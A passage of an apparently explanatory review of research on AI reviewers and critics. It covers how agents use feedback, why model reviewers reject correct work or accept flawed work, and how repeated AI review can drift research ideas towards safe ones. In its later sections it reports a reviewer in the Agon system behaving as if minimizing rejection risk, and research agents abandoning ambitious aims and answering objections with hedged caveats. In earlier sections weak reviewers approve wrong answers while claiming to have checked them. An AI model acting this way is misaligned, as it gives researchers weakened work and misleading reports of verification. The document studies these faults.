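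Feedback can't make up for an ability the agent lacks entirely. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic, the weakest agent, Qwen3.5-9B, gained 12.4 percentage points on one benchmark and 15.0 on another. On the third and hardest benchmark, DeepSWE, it solved nothing with or without feedback.

The 9B agent also shows why uptake can mislead. It was about as likely as a 30B agent to edit its code soon after receiving a note. But it resolved only about half of the issues in the two categories Opera raised with it most, while the 30B agent eventually resolved most of its issues.

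Mei and colleagues looked at tasks that an agent never solved alone and tasks that it always solved alone. With Opera, weaker agents solved fewer of the first group than stronger agents did, but they also failed fewer of the second, possibly because stronger agents act on feedback more readily, whether it is right or wrong. Some of these changes in outcome are luck, since an agent with a 30% chance of solving a task would fail three times in a row about a third of the time.

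The weakest agent could still gain the most overall because it had more failures to fix and fewer successes to spoil. For strong agents, screening out bad advice matters more. Opera checks each note against the evidence before sending it, and also checks whether an issue has been resolved. Removing both checks cut Qwen3.8-27B's gain on one benchmark from 7.9 points to 2.6.

### Feedback from a model that knows the answer

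A model revising its answers can fall short even when the feedback is nearly perfect. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, questions with known answers. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback with access to the correct answer and, for some tasks, the full solution. It was not supposed to reveal the answer, and a filter masked the answer if it did. The models could revise up to ten times.

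Accuracy usually rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME problems, even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below what they could have reached by using all the sound feedback. A separate model, o4-mini, classified the questions that two versions of Claude 3.7 never got right. Depending on the task and version, it attributed 63–100% of them to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback.

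Jiang and colleagues found no sign that the models' confidence, their familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps explained the failures. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone can't explain the failures.

The paper calls this "feedback resistance", but the term covers both feedback that a model disregards and feedback that it can't carry out. On multiple-choice questions, models often went back to an option that the feedback had ruled out, which suggests disregard. On multiplication with unfamiliar rules, no model got above 20% after ten rounds, which looks more like inability, although the feedback was also worse there. Disregard doesn't require a capability gap, since the solver in Yang and colleagues' pipeline often ignored a reviewer that was a copy of itself.

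Better feedback helped, but a shortfall remained. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with detailed feedback, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may make better use of feedback.

### When a stronger reviewer helps

The clearest evidence that a weak model can use a strong reviewer's feedback comes from an older experiment in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala et al., 2023). One model wrote a program. If the program failed a set of tests, a second model explained why and the first model tried to repair it. Code Llama repaired its programs better with explanations from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 than with its own, and GPT-3.5 did better with GPT-4's. These pairs also solved more problems than the weaker model did by writing the same number of programs from scratch.

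Olausson and colleagues then had human programmers explain what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 52.6% of the time with the human explanations, against 33.3% with its own. Most of this difference could be because the human explanations were more accurate. Out of 80 explanations from each source, 73 of the humans' looked correct, compared with 48 of GPT-4's. That is about 1.5 times as many, and the success rate was about 1.6 times as high.

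Olausson and colleagues also credit the humans with being better able to suggest large changes, such as treating the task as a different kind of problem. But among the explanations that looked correct, 29% of the humans' and 27% of GPT-4's suggested large changes. Even with human help, only 14.7% of repairs passed on competition-level problems, compared with 62.2% on introductory ones.

The apparent conflict with Kim and colleagues' result comes partly from how much better the stronger reviewer was. Their larger critics wrote only slightly better critiques than the smaller ones, so even an ideal refiner would have gained little. A stronger reviewer can make a big difference when a weak model's own feedback is poor. In Mei and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.5-9B could solve problems on only two benchmarks, where it gained at most 2.7 points from reviewing itself and at least 12.4 from GPT-5.6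 Sol's reviews.

The size of the request probably matters too, but the number of changes is a poor measure of size. When Chen, Li and colleagues asked their research agents to meet several criteria at once, the agents met most of them and damaged less of the existing report than when asked to meet one. The agents could meet most of those criteria by adding or correcting separate pieces of content. The changes to the martial-arts story had to fit together, and the refiner seems to have been unable to make them fit.

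With a local request, the refiner doesn't have to find the fault or decide what to do about it. Miller's reviews and Opera's notes both point to specific code. Opera's notes about a needed code change were associated with better results for every agent. Notes that only corrected an agent's reading of an error message were associated with better results for just the 9B agent. This evidence is only suggestive, because the different kinds of note arose in different situations.

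Tests also limit the harm a failed revision can do. In Olausson and colleagues' system, a program that passed never went back for repair, and a failed repair wasted only computation. The story task had no way to detect a half-finished redesign. Tests aren't essential, though, since Miller's 9.8-point gain came without running any. Letting the coder also run the examples in the problem statement and fix what failed added another 2.4 points. Tests aren't enough either, because Jiang and colleagues' models levelled off even though the system checked every answer.

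None of these experiments varied the size of the requested change while keeping the fault, the refiner and the tests the same. Doing so would require two critiques of the same fault, one asking for a local repair and the other for a redesign. Without that comparison, the explanation based on size rests mainly on a few chosen examples.

Some changes to a research paper, such as correcting a number in a table, are local and easy to check. Replacing the paper's main claim is harder because it may affect the analysis, figures, abstract and conclusion, and no test shows whether they are still consistent. A reviewer could split such a change into small steps, as Opera does with code, but later steps may undo earlier ones. When Chen, Li and colleagues gave Perplexity's research agent one new request per round, its report met 90% of the requests after the first revision, but after the third it met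 only 66% of all the requests made so far.

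## Why do reviewers reject correct work, and when do they accept wrong work instead?

Most of the feedback in the last section was sound but hard to carry out. Reviewers also reject correct drafts. Often the reviewer solves the problem again, makes a mistake, and concludes that the draft is wrong because the two answers differ.

Zhou and colleagues give an example from probability. Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball to Alice's. How likely is it that the bags end up with the same contents? When Bob draws, two of the six balls in his bag are the colour that Alice moved. Returning either one makes the bags match, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3.

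A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, correctly answered 1/3 to this problem. GPT-4o reviewed the answer and agreed that two of the six balls would work. It then claimed that Bob had to return one specific ball, gave the probability as 1/5 even though one ball in six would be 1/6, and rejected the draft because its answer didn't match.

A reviewer can also go wrong by bringing in a theorem that doesn't help. In a problem that Tanveer labels omni_0076, the research model had correctly counted 17 circles. The reviewer was the same model, so there was no capability gap. It objected that the circles might not all be distinct, and argued for a lower count by citing the nine-point circle, which passes through the midpoints of a triangle's sides and six other special points. The research model accepted the critique and changed its answer to 7.

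The objection fails. The numbers fit a problem about six points, the corners of a triangle and the midpoints of its sides. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six points. In three of them, the points all lie on one side of the triangle, so no circle passes through them, which leaves 17. The nine-point circle passes through the three midpoints and normally misses all the corners, so it is one of the 17 and gives no reason to lower the count.

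In another of Tanveer's examples, about placing bishops on a chessboard, the same reviewer used a formula without justifying it. The formula gives 42, but the right answer is 38. Tanveer chose these examples because they are clear, so they can't show how common such mistakes are.

Zhou and colleagues measured this for GPT-4o. They sampled 5,000 correct answers at each level of difficulty and had GPT-4.1-mini check GPT-4o's reviews of them for two things: whether GPT-4o had worked out all or part of its own solution, and whether that solution contained a mistake. Such mistakes became more common as the problems got harder, and they appeared in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems.

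The other 61% need a different explanation, and some may not be reviewer errors. Zhou and colleagues count an answer as correct if the final result matches the answer key, however the model reached it. That makes it a "false rejection" when a reviewer rejects a lucky guess for its bad reasoning. Lucky guesses probably make up a larger share of the correct answers on hard problems, especially multiple-choice ones.

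One of their examples comes close to this. The question was whether "platypuses are reptiles" follows from four statements, one of which is that platypuses are mammals. The answer key lists "uncertain", because no statement rules out a mammal being a reptile. Llama-3.1-8B answered "uncertain", but part of its reasoning was that being a reptile would contradict being a mammal, which points to "no". The reviewer, Qwen2.5-72B, mostly approved of the reasoning and rejected the draft on the grounds that the answer should be "no".

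### Hard problems

Zhou and colleagues used 15 models: GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Every model reviewed answers from all 15. The problems came from 12 benchmarks, with 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 testing college-level knowledge and 901 in verbal reasoning. They measured each problem's difficulty by the 15 models' average pass rate. Reviewers saw four correct and four wrong answers from each model to each problem, if the model had produced enough of both.

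As the problems got harder, the reviewers accepted a smaller share of the correct answers. This held in all three subjects and across model families. The share of wrong answers they rejected showed no consistent trend.

A simple calculation shows why difficulty might affect one share much more than the other. Imagine a reviewer that only solves the problem and compares answers. Let *s* be the chance that it gets the right answer, and *m* the chance that a wrong answer of its own happens to match a wrong draft. Then:

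share of correct drafts accepted = *s*

share of wrong drafts rejected = 1 − (1 − *s*)·*m*

Suppose *m* is 0.1 and *s* falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The reviewer then accepts 30% of correct drafts instead of 90%. It still rejects 93% of wrong drafts, down from 99%, because there are many possible errors and the two models rarely make the same one.

When a question has only a few possible answers, a reviewer's wrong answer is more likely to match the one in a wrong draft, and the reviewer can do worse than guessing. If a reviewer always gets a three-option question wrong, it rejects every correct draft. It also accepts about half of the wrong drafts, because each contains one of the two wrong options. Its balanced accuracy is (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25. With ten options, the same reviewer would score about 0.44. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracies below 0.5 on hard verbal reasoning questions, some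 of which have only three options, and they attribute them to this kind of matching. They saw no such effect on the ten-option knowledge questions.

Real reviewers do more than compare answers. Most accepted over 70% of correct drafts on problems that every model had solved at least once, and they also accepted far more wrong drafts than this calculation predicts.

### Strong research models

How many wrong drafts a reviewer accepts depends heavily on which model wrote them. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. If Qwen2.5-72B had only compared each answer with its own, it would have had to make the same mistake as Qwen3-32B in 83% of these cases. That is implausible, so reading the drafts must have led it to accept wrong answers.

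Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every research model had got wrong at least once, and compared one wrong answer from each model, so the problems were no harder for one model than for the other.

Weaker and stronger research models made different kinds of errors. One question asked for the chance that two numbers, each drawn at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even, though the correct probability is 13/18. A reviewer can catch a contradiction like that without being able to solve the problem. Stronger models tend to miss a case early and then reason consistently from there. When GPT-4.1-mini searched nearly 99,000 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mistakes and missing final answers, it found fewer of these problems in answers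 from stronger research models.

The research model's strength had much less effect on correct drafts. Reviewers accepted slightly more of them when the research model was stronger, even though stronger work might be harder to follow. In these experiments, false rejections came mainly from hard problems, and a strong research model mainly increased false acceptances.

The same patterns appeared with a 235-billion-parameter reviewer and with two other wordings of the reviewer's instructions. They also appeared with two reasoning models, except that these were better at catching errors on easier problems. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. An AI research system is likely to face both difficulties at once, since research questions are hard and developers have good reason to give them to their best model.

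A strong research model can make each rejection less trustworthy simply by making fewer errors. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 drafts from each of two research models. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer rejected, which was 68% for the weaker model and 17% for the stronger one. The other inputs are assumed for illustration: the weaker model gets half of its drafts right and the stronger one 90%, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the weaker model's correct drafts and 97% of the stronger model's.

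| | Weaker research model | Stronger research model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts | 500 | 900 |
| Correct drafts rejected | 50 | 27 |
| Wrong drafts rejected | 340 | 17 |
| Share of rejections that are false | 13% | 61% |
| Wrong drafts accepted | 160 | 83 |
| Share of accepted drafts that are wrong | 26% | 9% |

With the stronger model, the reviewer rejects a smaller share of correct drafts, but most of its rejections are now mistakes. It also does little to reduce the share of drafts that are wrong, cutting it from 10% to 9%, compared with a cut from 50% to 26% for the weaker model.

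There is also some evidence that reviewers find a strong model's correct work harder to accept. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those by GPT-5, which got more solutions fully correct. Gemini may have had trouble following GPT-5's arguments, or just favoured its own way of writing a proof.

### Passing nearly every step

*Hard2Verify* gives the most detailed picture of false acceptance. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of the problems were open-ended, so a reviewer could not just compare final answers. Human annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, marked all 1,860 steps, taking 90 minutes per solution on average before three rounds of checking. They passed 1,080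 steps but only 42 whole solutions.

Twenty-nine models then reviewed the same solutions without seeing the official ones. The table shows seven of these models. A solution counts as accepted only if the reviewer passed every step.

| Reviewer | Correct steps rejected | Wrong steps accepted | Correct solutions rejected, out of 42 | Flawed solutions accepted, out of 158 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 21.3% | 6 | 10 |
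| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.9% | 21.4% | 8 | 15 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5.5% | 38.3% | 5 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 56.3% | 1 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.7% | 67.4% | 14 | 63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 85.9% | 1 | 126 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.6% | 89.9% | 1 | 132 |

Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 rejected hardly any correct steps, but only because they rejected hardly any steps at all, so they would be nearly useless as reviewers.

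The figures for wrong steps slightly overstate the problem. The annotators marked every step that depended on an earlier error as wrong, so a reviewer that missed the first error could easily miss all the steps built on it. The figures for whole solutions avoid this flaw but are almost as bad. Llama-3.3-70B passed 132 of the 158 flawed solutions from beginning to end.

Many of the missed errors were gaps in an argument. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation held at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 left one case out of a proof by cases. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted both solutions. Everything written in such a draft may look right, so the reviewer has to notice what is missing. Research papers can have similar gaps, such as an untested alternative explanation.

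A weak reviewer's approval can sound like a careful check. In Tanveer's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B approved a wrong answer after going back over the draft's steps and calling them correct. It praised the calculation of a circle's area as π/4 and said that this led to the correct final answer of 6, when the right answer was 133.

More reasoning helps with this kind of error. Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score for marking steps, which combines both kinds of accuracy, from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick attempts by gpt-oss-20B brought no real improvement. *Hard2Verify* suggests that one careful reading helps more than many quick ones because a reviewer has to work through the steps in order.

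### Judging what the reviewer could not have written

The *Hard2Verify* comparison described earlier, between writing steps and checking them, gives some credit to models that simply approve their own work. A newer experiment avoids this by making the reviewer choose between a corrected answer and an uncorrected one.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took OpenAI's o3's answers to 500 difficult requests about software, mathematics and logic, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in them. For example, a database command for deleting inactive users might lose its condition and delete every user. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then each tried to improve every faulty answer, once with feedback about the error and once without.

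Qwen3-8B fixed some errors only when it had feedback. This gave pairs of answers in which one was clearly better, and Gemini 3 Flash had to pick the better one. Gemini 3 Flash chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without feedback, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback.

A model can often recognize a correction that it did not find alone, but less reliably than one it could find. Some errors may be harder to notice, which would make them harder both to fix and to judge, so this doesn't prove that being unable to fix an error makes a model worse at judging it. Choosing between two answers is also easier than deciding whether a single draft is correct, because the reviewer can focus on where they differ.

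A stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did worse when the answers came from a stronger model. It chose the corrected answer in 80.9% of the pairs from Qwen3-8B but only 54.6% of those from Gemini 3 Flash. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that strong models' errors are harder to catch. How the pairs were selected may explain much of the gap, though, since an error that Gemini 3 Flash could not fix without feedback is likely to be subtle.

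Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested real conversations in which users had complained about an answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the answer that addressed the complaint in only 34% of the pairs of answers from Gemini 3 Flash. That figure is less reliable because a model decided which answers addressed the complaint, and its decisions on this data agreed poorly with a human check.

### Do abler reviewers err towards rejection?

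Small reviewers seem to accept too many answers even when they have the answer key. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 models with at most 14 billion parameters judge answers to questions from eight benchmarks, and gave them the correct answer or solution for each question. The best three models misjudged about one answer in ten, and in 60–65% of those errors they accepted a wrong answer.

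Those percentages understate how lenient the models were, because they probably reviewed fewer wrong answers than correct ones. The two models that wrote the answers solved 95% and 82% of the problems on one of the benchmarks. If 80% of all the answers were correct, a reviewer with these error figures would accept about a third of the wrong answers and reject only about 5% of the correct ones.

These reviewers had the answer key and little reason to solve the problem again, so their false rejections had other causes. In competition mathematics, they sometimes rejected correct solutions that used uncommon notation or an unusual derivation. Such rejections could matter more in research, where an unusual derivation may be the main contribution.

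More reasoning did not always help reviewers. On one set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B was right 96.0% of the time when it had to answer at once and 85.5% when it could reason at length. Laddha and colleagues found that it tended to follow the draft's plausible steps and then agree with a wrong answer. Starting a review by retracing the draft's argument seems to carry this risk, but solving the problem afresh first risks the mistake GPT-4o made with the coloured balls.

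The reviewer's instructions can also make it accept more wrong answers or reject more correct ones. When Laddha and colleagues told LLaMA-3.1-8B to be lenient, its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6% because it accepted wrong answers with plausible reasoning. When they told Phi-4-mini to be strict and let it reason at length, its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 75.7% because its reasoning led it to reject correct answers. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B's quick verdicts varied by less than 0.1 points across six such instructions.

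Two larger models erred in opposite directions in a test reported in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026). The models judged 931 records of AI agents attempting tasks on a phone. Human annotators had marked 53% of the attempts as successful. Wang and colleagues tried six judging methods with each model, then looked at the hard cases, which nearly every method got wrong.

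| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 48 | 78 |
| Successes rejected | 30 | 7 |
| Failures accepted | 18 | 71 |
| Accuracy with its best method | 90.8% | 85.7% |

GPT-5-mini seems to be the more capable judge and made more false rejections, which suggests that more capable reviewers lean towards rejection. But it was more accurate than the other model with only three of the six methods. The two models also come from different companies, so training, rather than ability, could explain their different leanings.

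*Hard2Verify* tested many more models. The best two reviewers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rejected 14% and 19% of the correct solutions and accepted 6% and 9% of the flawed ones. Most of the weaker reviewers accepted flawed solutions at a much higher rate than they rejected correct ones. The main difference is that the best two accepted far fewer flawed solutions, 10 and 15 compared with over 120 for weak reviewers. They also rejected a few more correct solutions, six and eight compared with one, but with only 42 correct solutions, some of that increase could be chance.

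Even the two best reviewers appear lenient when judging single steps. GPT-5 accepted 21.3% of the wrong steps and rejected 5.6% of the correct ones. It leans towards rejection only on whole solutions, because one rejected step causes the whole solution to be rejected. Flawed solutions usually contain several wrong steps, so the reviewer has more than one chance to catch an error, but it can also reject a correct solution by wrongly objecting to any of its steps.

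This effect could be large for a research paper, which may contain dozens of claims. A reviewer that wrongly objects to 2% of correct claims and rejects a paper for any objection would reject 64% of flawless papers with 50 claims if its mistakes were independent. They probably aren't independent, so the true share would be lower. By the same calculation, GPT-5 should have rejected about 40% of correct solutions with nine steps, roughly the average length, but it rejected 14%. Still, a reviewer of long drafts needs a way to separate serious objections from minor ones.

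Abler reviewers do not always reject more. In *Hard2Verify*, Qwen2.5-14B, one of the weaker reviewers, rejected a third of the correct solutions, more than twice GPT-5's share. Zhou and colleagues found that, on verbal reasoning answers from the strongest research model, GPT-4o accepted more of both the correct and the wrong answers than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. In Tanveer's experiment, self-review rejected 35% of the correct answers, while gpt-oss-20b, the more useful reviewer, rejected far fewer.

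The evidence that more capable reviewers accept wrong work less often is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they reject correct work more often. How often a reviewer rejects correct work seems to depend at least as much on its training, its instructions and the length of the draft as on its capability.

### When the answer key is wrong

All of these error rates assume that the humans who marked the drafts were right, which is less certain for research problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics and compared its final answers with human solutions. Several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right and exposed errors in the human solutions. The model's final score was 49 out of 50, so most of the initial rejections must have been false.

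Such a false rejection would come from a mistake in the solution used for comparison, as in the ball problem. A disagreement is weaker evidence against a draft when the research model that wrote it is stronger. Some of GPT-5's six "false rejections" in *Hard2Verify* could be correct rejections of errors that the annotators missed, although the official solutions and repeated checks make this less likely.

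With a physics calculation, people can at least settle the disagreement by checking both derivations. The research model can do the same if the reviewer shows its own solution or identifies the step it disputes. GPT-4o's review of the ball problem would have given the research model enough to check, because it accepted that two of the six balls met the condition and then gave a probability that contradicted this. If the review had only rejected the answer, the research model could have checked only its own correct work.

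## What do wrong rejections do to a research project over many rounds?

Wrongly rejecting a mathematics answer loses at most that one answer. A research project goes through many reviews, of its idea, plan, experiments and paper, and a wrong rejection at any of them can stop the project or change its direction. There is no answer key to check the rejection against, and nobody tests an idea after the system has dropped it.

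Even expert reviewers often disagree about research. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recount in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*.

New work is especially hard to judge because both new ideas and mistakes depart from what the reviewer knows. Some of the small reviewers that Laddha and colleagues tested rejected correct solutions because the derivation was unusual.

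### Surviving several reviews

A reviewer's bias against unusual ideas can compound over repeated reviews. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good conventional idea passes each review with probability 0.9, and an equally good but unusual idea with probability 0.5. If the verdicts are independent, 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the conventional ideas pass three reviews, but only 0.5³ = 12.5% of the unusual ones do. If there are equal numbers of each at the start, conventional ideas outnumber unusual ones by 1.8 to 1 after one review and by almost 6 to 1 after three.

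The verdicts may be correlated, because the reviewers share training data or the same instructions. A simple way to model this is to assume that all three reviews return the same verdict with probability *c* and are otherwise independent. If *q* is the chance of passing one review, then:

share surviving = *c*·*q* + (1 − *c*)·*q*³

The table adds flawed ideas, which pass each review with probability 0.3.

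| | Conventional good ideas | Unusual good ideas | Flawed ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent verdicts (*c* = 0) | 73% | 12.5% | 3% |
| Partly correlated (*c* = 0.5) | 81% | 31% | 16% |
| Identical verdicts (*c* = 1) | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| Independent, two approvals of three needed | 97% | 50% | 22% |

Correlated verdicts save unusual ideas only because the second and third reviewers reject fewer additional ideas, so they save flawed ideas too. An unusual idea that one independent reviewer rejects still has an even chance with the next, but an appeal is useless if every reviewer would give the same verdict. Requiring approval from two of three independent reviewers keeps as many unusual ideas as identical verdicts do and lets fewer flawed ones through.

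AI reviewers' verdicts are probably correlated, because their criticisms overlap. Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals with reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They paired each reviewer's criticisms with every other reviewer's criticisms of the same paper. About 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point about the same part of the paper, versus about 3% of the pairs from two humans.

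Some of this difference comes from review length. The AI reviews contained about four criticisms each and the human ones about nine, and longer reviews produce more pairs that can't match. After adjustment for length, an AI's criticism had roughly 0.9 matches in another AI's review, and a human's had roughly 0.3 in another human's, so the difference is closer to threefold than sevenfold.

Using models from different companies may not make reviews independent. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system, Agon, in which reviewers built on several companies' models gave high scores to a draft that human readers immediately found absurd. The draft's abstract began "In eight of the nine experiments that we conducted". In this case the reviewers all wrongly accepted a bad draft, but reviewers could also share a reason for rejecting good work.

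Most research systems revise a rejected idea instead of discarding it. For these systems, the survival figures describe the share of ideas that get through unchanged. The loss is harder to see because the project continues with a weaker idea. Sun and colleagues report that a well-designed project often goes through dozens of versions. If each version had a 3% chance of a needless change to the central idea, fewer than half of all projects would still have their original idea after 24 versions.

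### Do reviewers mark down unusual ideas?

The example assumes a strong bias against unusual ideas, and the evidence for one is mixed. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues in which human evaluators, randomly assigned to research proposals, gave lower scores to highly novel ones. It also cites a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals in which humans were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as novel, but GPT-4o was not. Not rewarding novelty is a milder fault than penalizing it, but it still removes a reason to take risks.

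*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) compared review scores with what happened to papers after publication. One measure was disruption, which is high when later papers cite a paper without also citing the work it built on. More disruptive papers got lower scores from both humans and models. The correlation was −0.09 for humans and −0.21 for gpt-oss-120b, the model with the strongest correlation, but even the latter accounts for only about 4% of the variation in scores. On a separate measure of novelty, the correlation was weakly positive for most models and weakly negative for humans, so the size and even the direction of the bias depend on the measure.

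The same models were far too generous, with average scores from 7.6 to 9.0 out of ten, while human scores mostly fell between 3 and 7. A reviewer like this would rarely reject anything at a fixed threshold. It could still eliminate unusual ideas in a system that ranks candidates and keeps the top few, because only the order matters there.

Specialized AI reviewers also differ in how often they judge work to be novel. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, human reviewers called the contribution novel in 62% of their claims about novelty, compared with 83% for the AI reviewer SEA and 41% for DeepReview. Replacing one AI reviewer with the other could therefore change whether unusual ideas are accepted, even if the research model stays the same.

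A reviewer may also focus on whether a proposal follows the rules. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) had models review six British grant proposals in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*. People found the feedback largely valid but more focused on compliance than on the merits of the proposal as a whole. That emphasis would tend to favour a plan in a familiar form.

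### How an idea drifts

Agon's builders saw two faults combine at the idea stage, where a reviewer scores each idea and a refiner revises it. The reviewer undervalued ideas that were unlikely to work but would be transformative if they did. Sun and colleagues write that it behaved as if the goal were to minimize the risk of rejection. The refiner accepted every criticism without checking it.

Sun and colleagues describe a case in which the reviewer objected that an existing paper conflicted with the idea's claim to be new. The reviewer had read only that paper's abstract, and there was no conflict, but the refiner changed the idea anyway. After several rounds of such changes, the idea had become a safe, uninteresting benchmark proposal. They call this a loop in which conservative criticism and unchecked obedience push a project towards mediocrity.

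Agon's stopping rule may make this worse for the best ideas. Refinement stops once the version number reaches the idea's score minus two, so an idea that scores 4 can stop at version 2, while one that scores 9 has to reach version 7. The highest-scoring ideas therefore go through the most revisions, which gives a refiner that obeys the reviewer more chances to weaken them.

Sun and colleagues tried to counter the reviewer's caution by having it judge an idea's likelihood of success and its impact separately, then look up the score in a table. An unlikely idea with exceptional impact gets a 6, the same as a likely idea with medium impact. They don't report how much this helped. In one place they classify both faults as fixable with a change of prompt, and in another as not currently addressed.

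All of this evidence comes from deploying Agon for three months in more than ten fields, not from a controlled measurement. Sun and colleagues don't say how often ideas drifted. They also didn't develop the same ideas without a reviewer, so some might have become dull anyway.

Research agents can lower their aims before any reviewer sees a draft. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after quick tests on small datasets, and only later sent a draft for review.

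*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) found that 219,655 ideas from five agent frameworks stayed much closer to the papers they started from than later human work did. This shows that ideas from AI systems tend to be conventional, but it doesn't separate the effect of reviews from the models' own tendencies.

A more direct test found no sign that critiques pull ideas back towards their starting point. *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?* (2026) had a model revise research ideas twice and measured how far each idea moved from existing work on a numerical map of meaning. Ideas moved 0.063 further away when the model received a reviewer's feedback, and 0.045 further away when it was only told to write an improved version. But the feedback did not bring the ideas closer to what researchers went on to do. Two revisions may be too few to show the drift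 that Agon's builders describe.

A drift could also spread from one project to the next if developers adjust their research models to get better reviews. Liu and colleagues model this for a whole research community. Let *x* be the share of authors who write mainly to get accepted, and *y* the share of reviews that rely on superficial signs of quality. Two quantities then drive the model:

authors' advantage from playing safe = *α* + *βy*

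reviewers' advantage from superficial review = *γ* + *κx*

If *β* and *κ* are positive, each habit makes the other more rewarding. When *α* and *γ* are negative but *α* + *β* and *γ* + *κ* are positive, the community has two stable states: either authors explore and reviewers check carefully, or authors play safe and reviewers skim. Nobody gains by changing alone in the second state, because an author who explores gets a superficial review and a reviewer who checks carefully has more work. Liu and colleagues chose the numbers in their simulations for illustration, so the model shows how such a trap could work but isn't evidence that research is in one.

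### Wrong criticisms and excessive ones

A refiner that follows every criticism does more damage the more often the criticisms are wrong. For the *Nature* comparison, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms in their own fields. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
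| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human, but more of their criticisms were worth having. GPT-5.2's lead over the best human in the last column is statistically significant, while the other two models' leads could be due to chance. No human reviewer raised about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms, and 82% of those were correct.

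Even GPT-5.2's errors add up over many rounds. About 14% of its criticisms were wrong or unclear, and an AI review contained about four criticisms, so ten reviews would include five or six that were wrong or unclear. A human author can ignore those, but Agon's refiner would have acted on all of them, and Fujimura's compliant research agent might have acted on most.

The scientists also left 260 comments about weaknesses in the AI reviews. The most common complaint (54 comments) was that the reviewer didn't know what was normal in the field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle-physics paper because it lacked details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because the CERN collaboration keeps them internally and nobody expects authors to release them.

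Another 46 comments were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope, and 37 were about reviewers overlooking something in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in its climate models, but the paper's methods section described the correction with an equation.

Excessive demands can do harm even when each criticism is correct, because the important criticisms get lost among the minor ones. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the reviews the agents received included many of the objections that human experts later raised. The most serious was that the agents had tested their ideas on hand-picked or synthetic examples. But the reviews also included many minor points, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They responded to basic objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats,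 without rethinking the data or the method. One of the final AI reviews criticized "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers".
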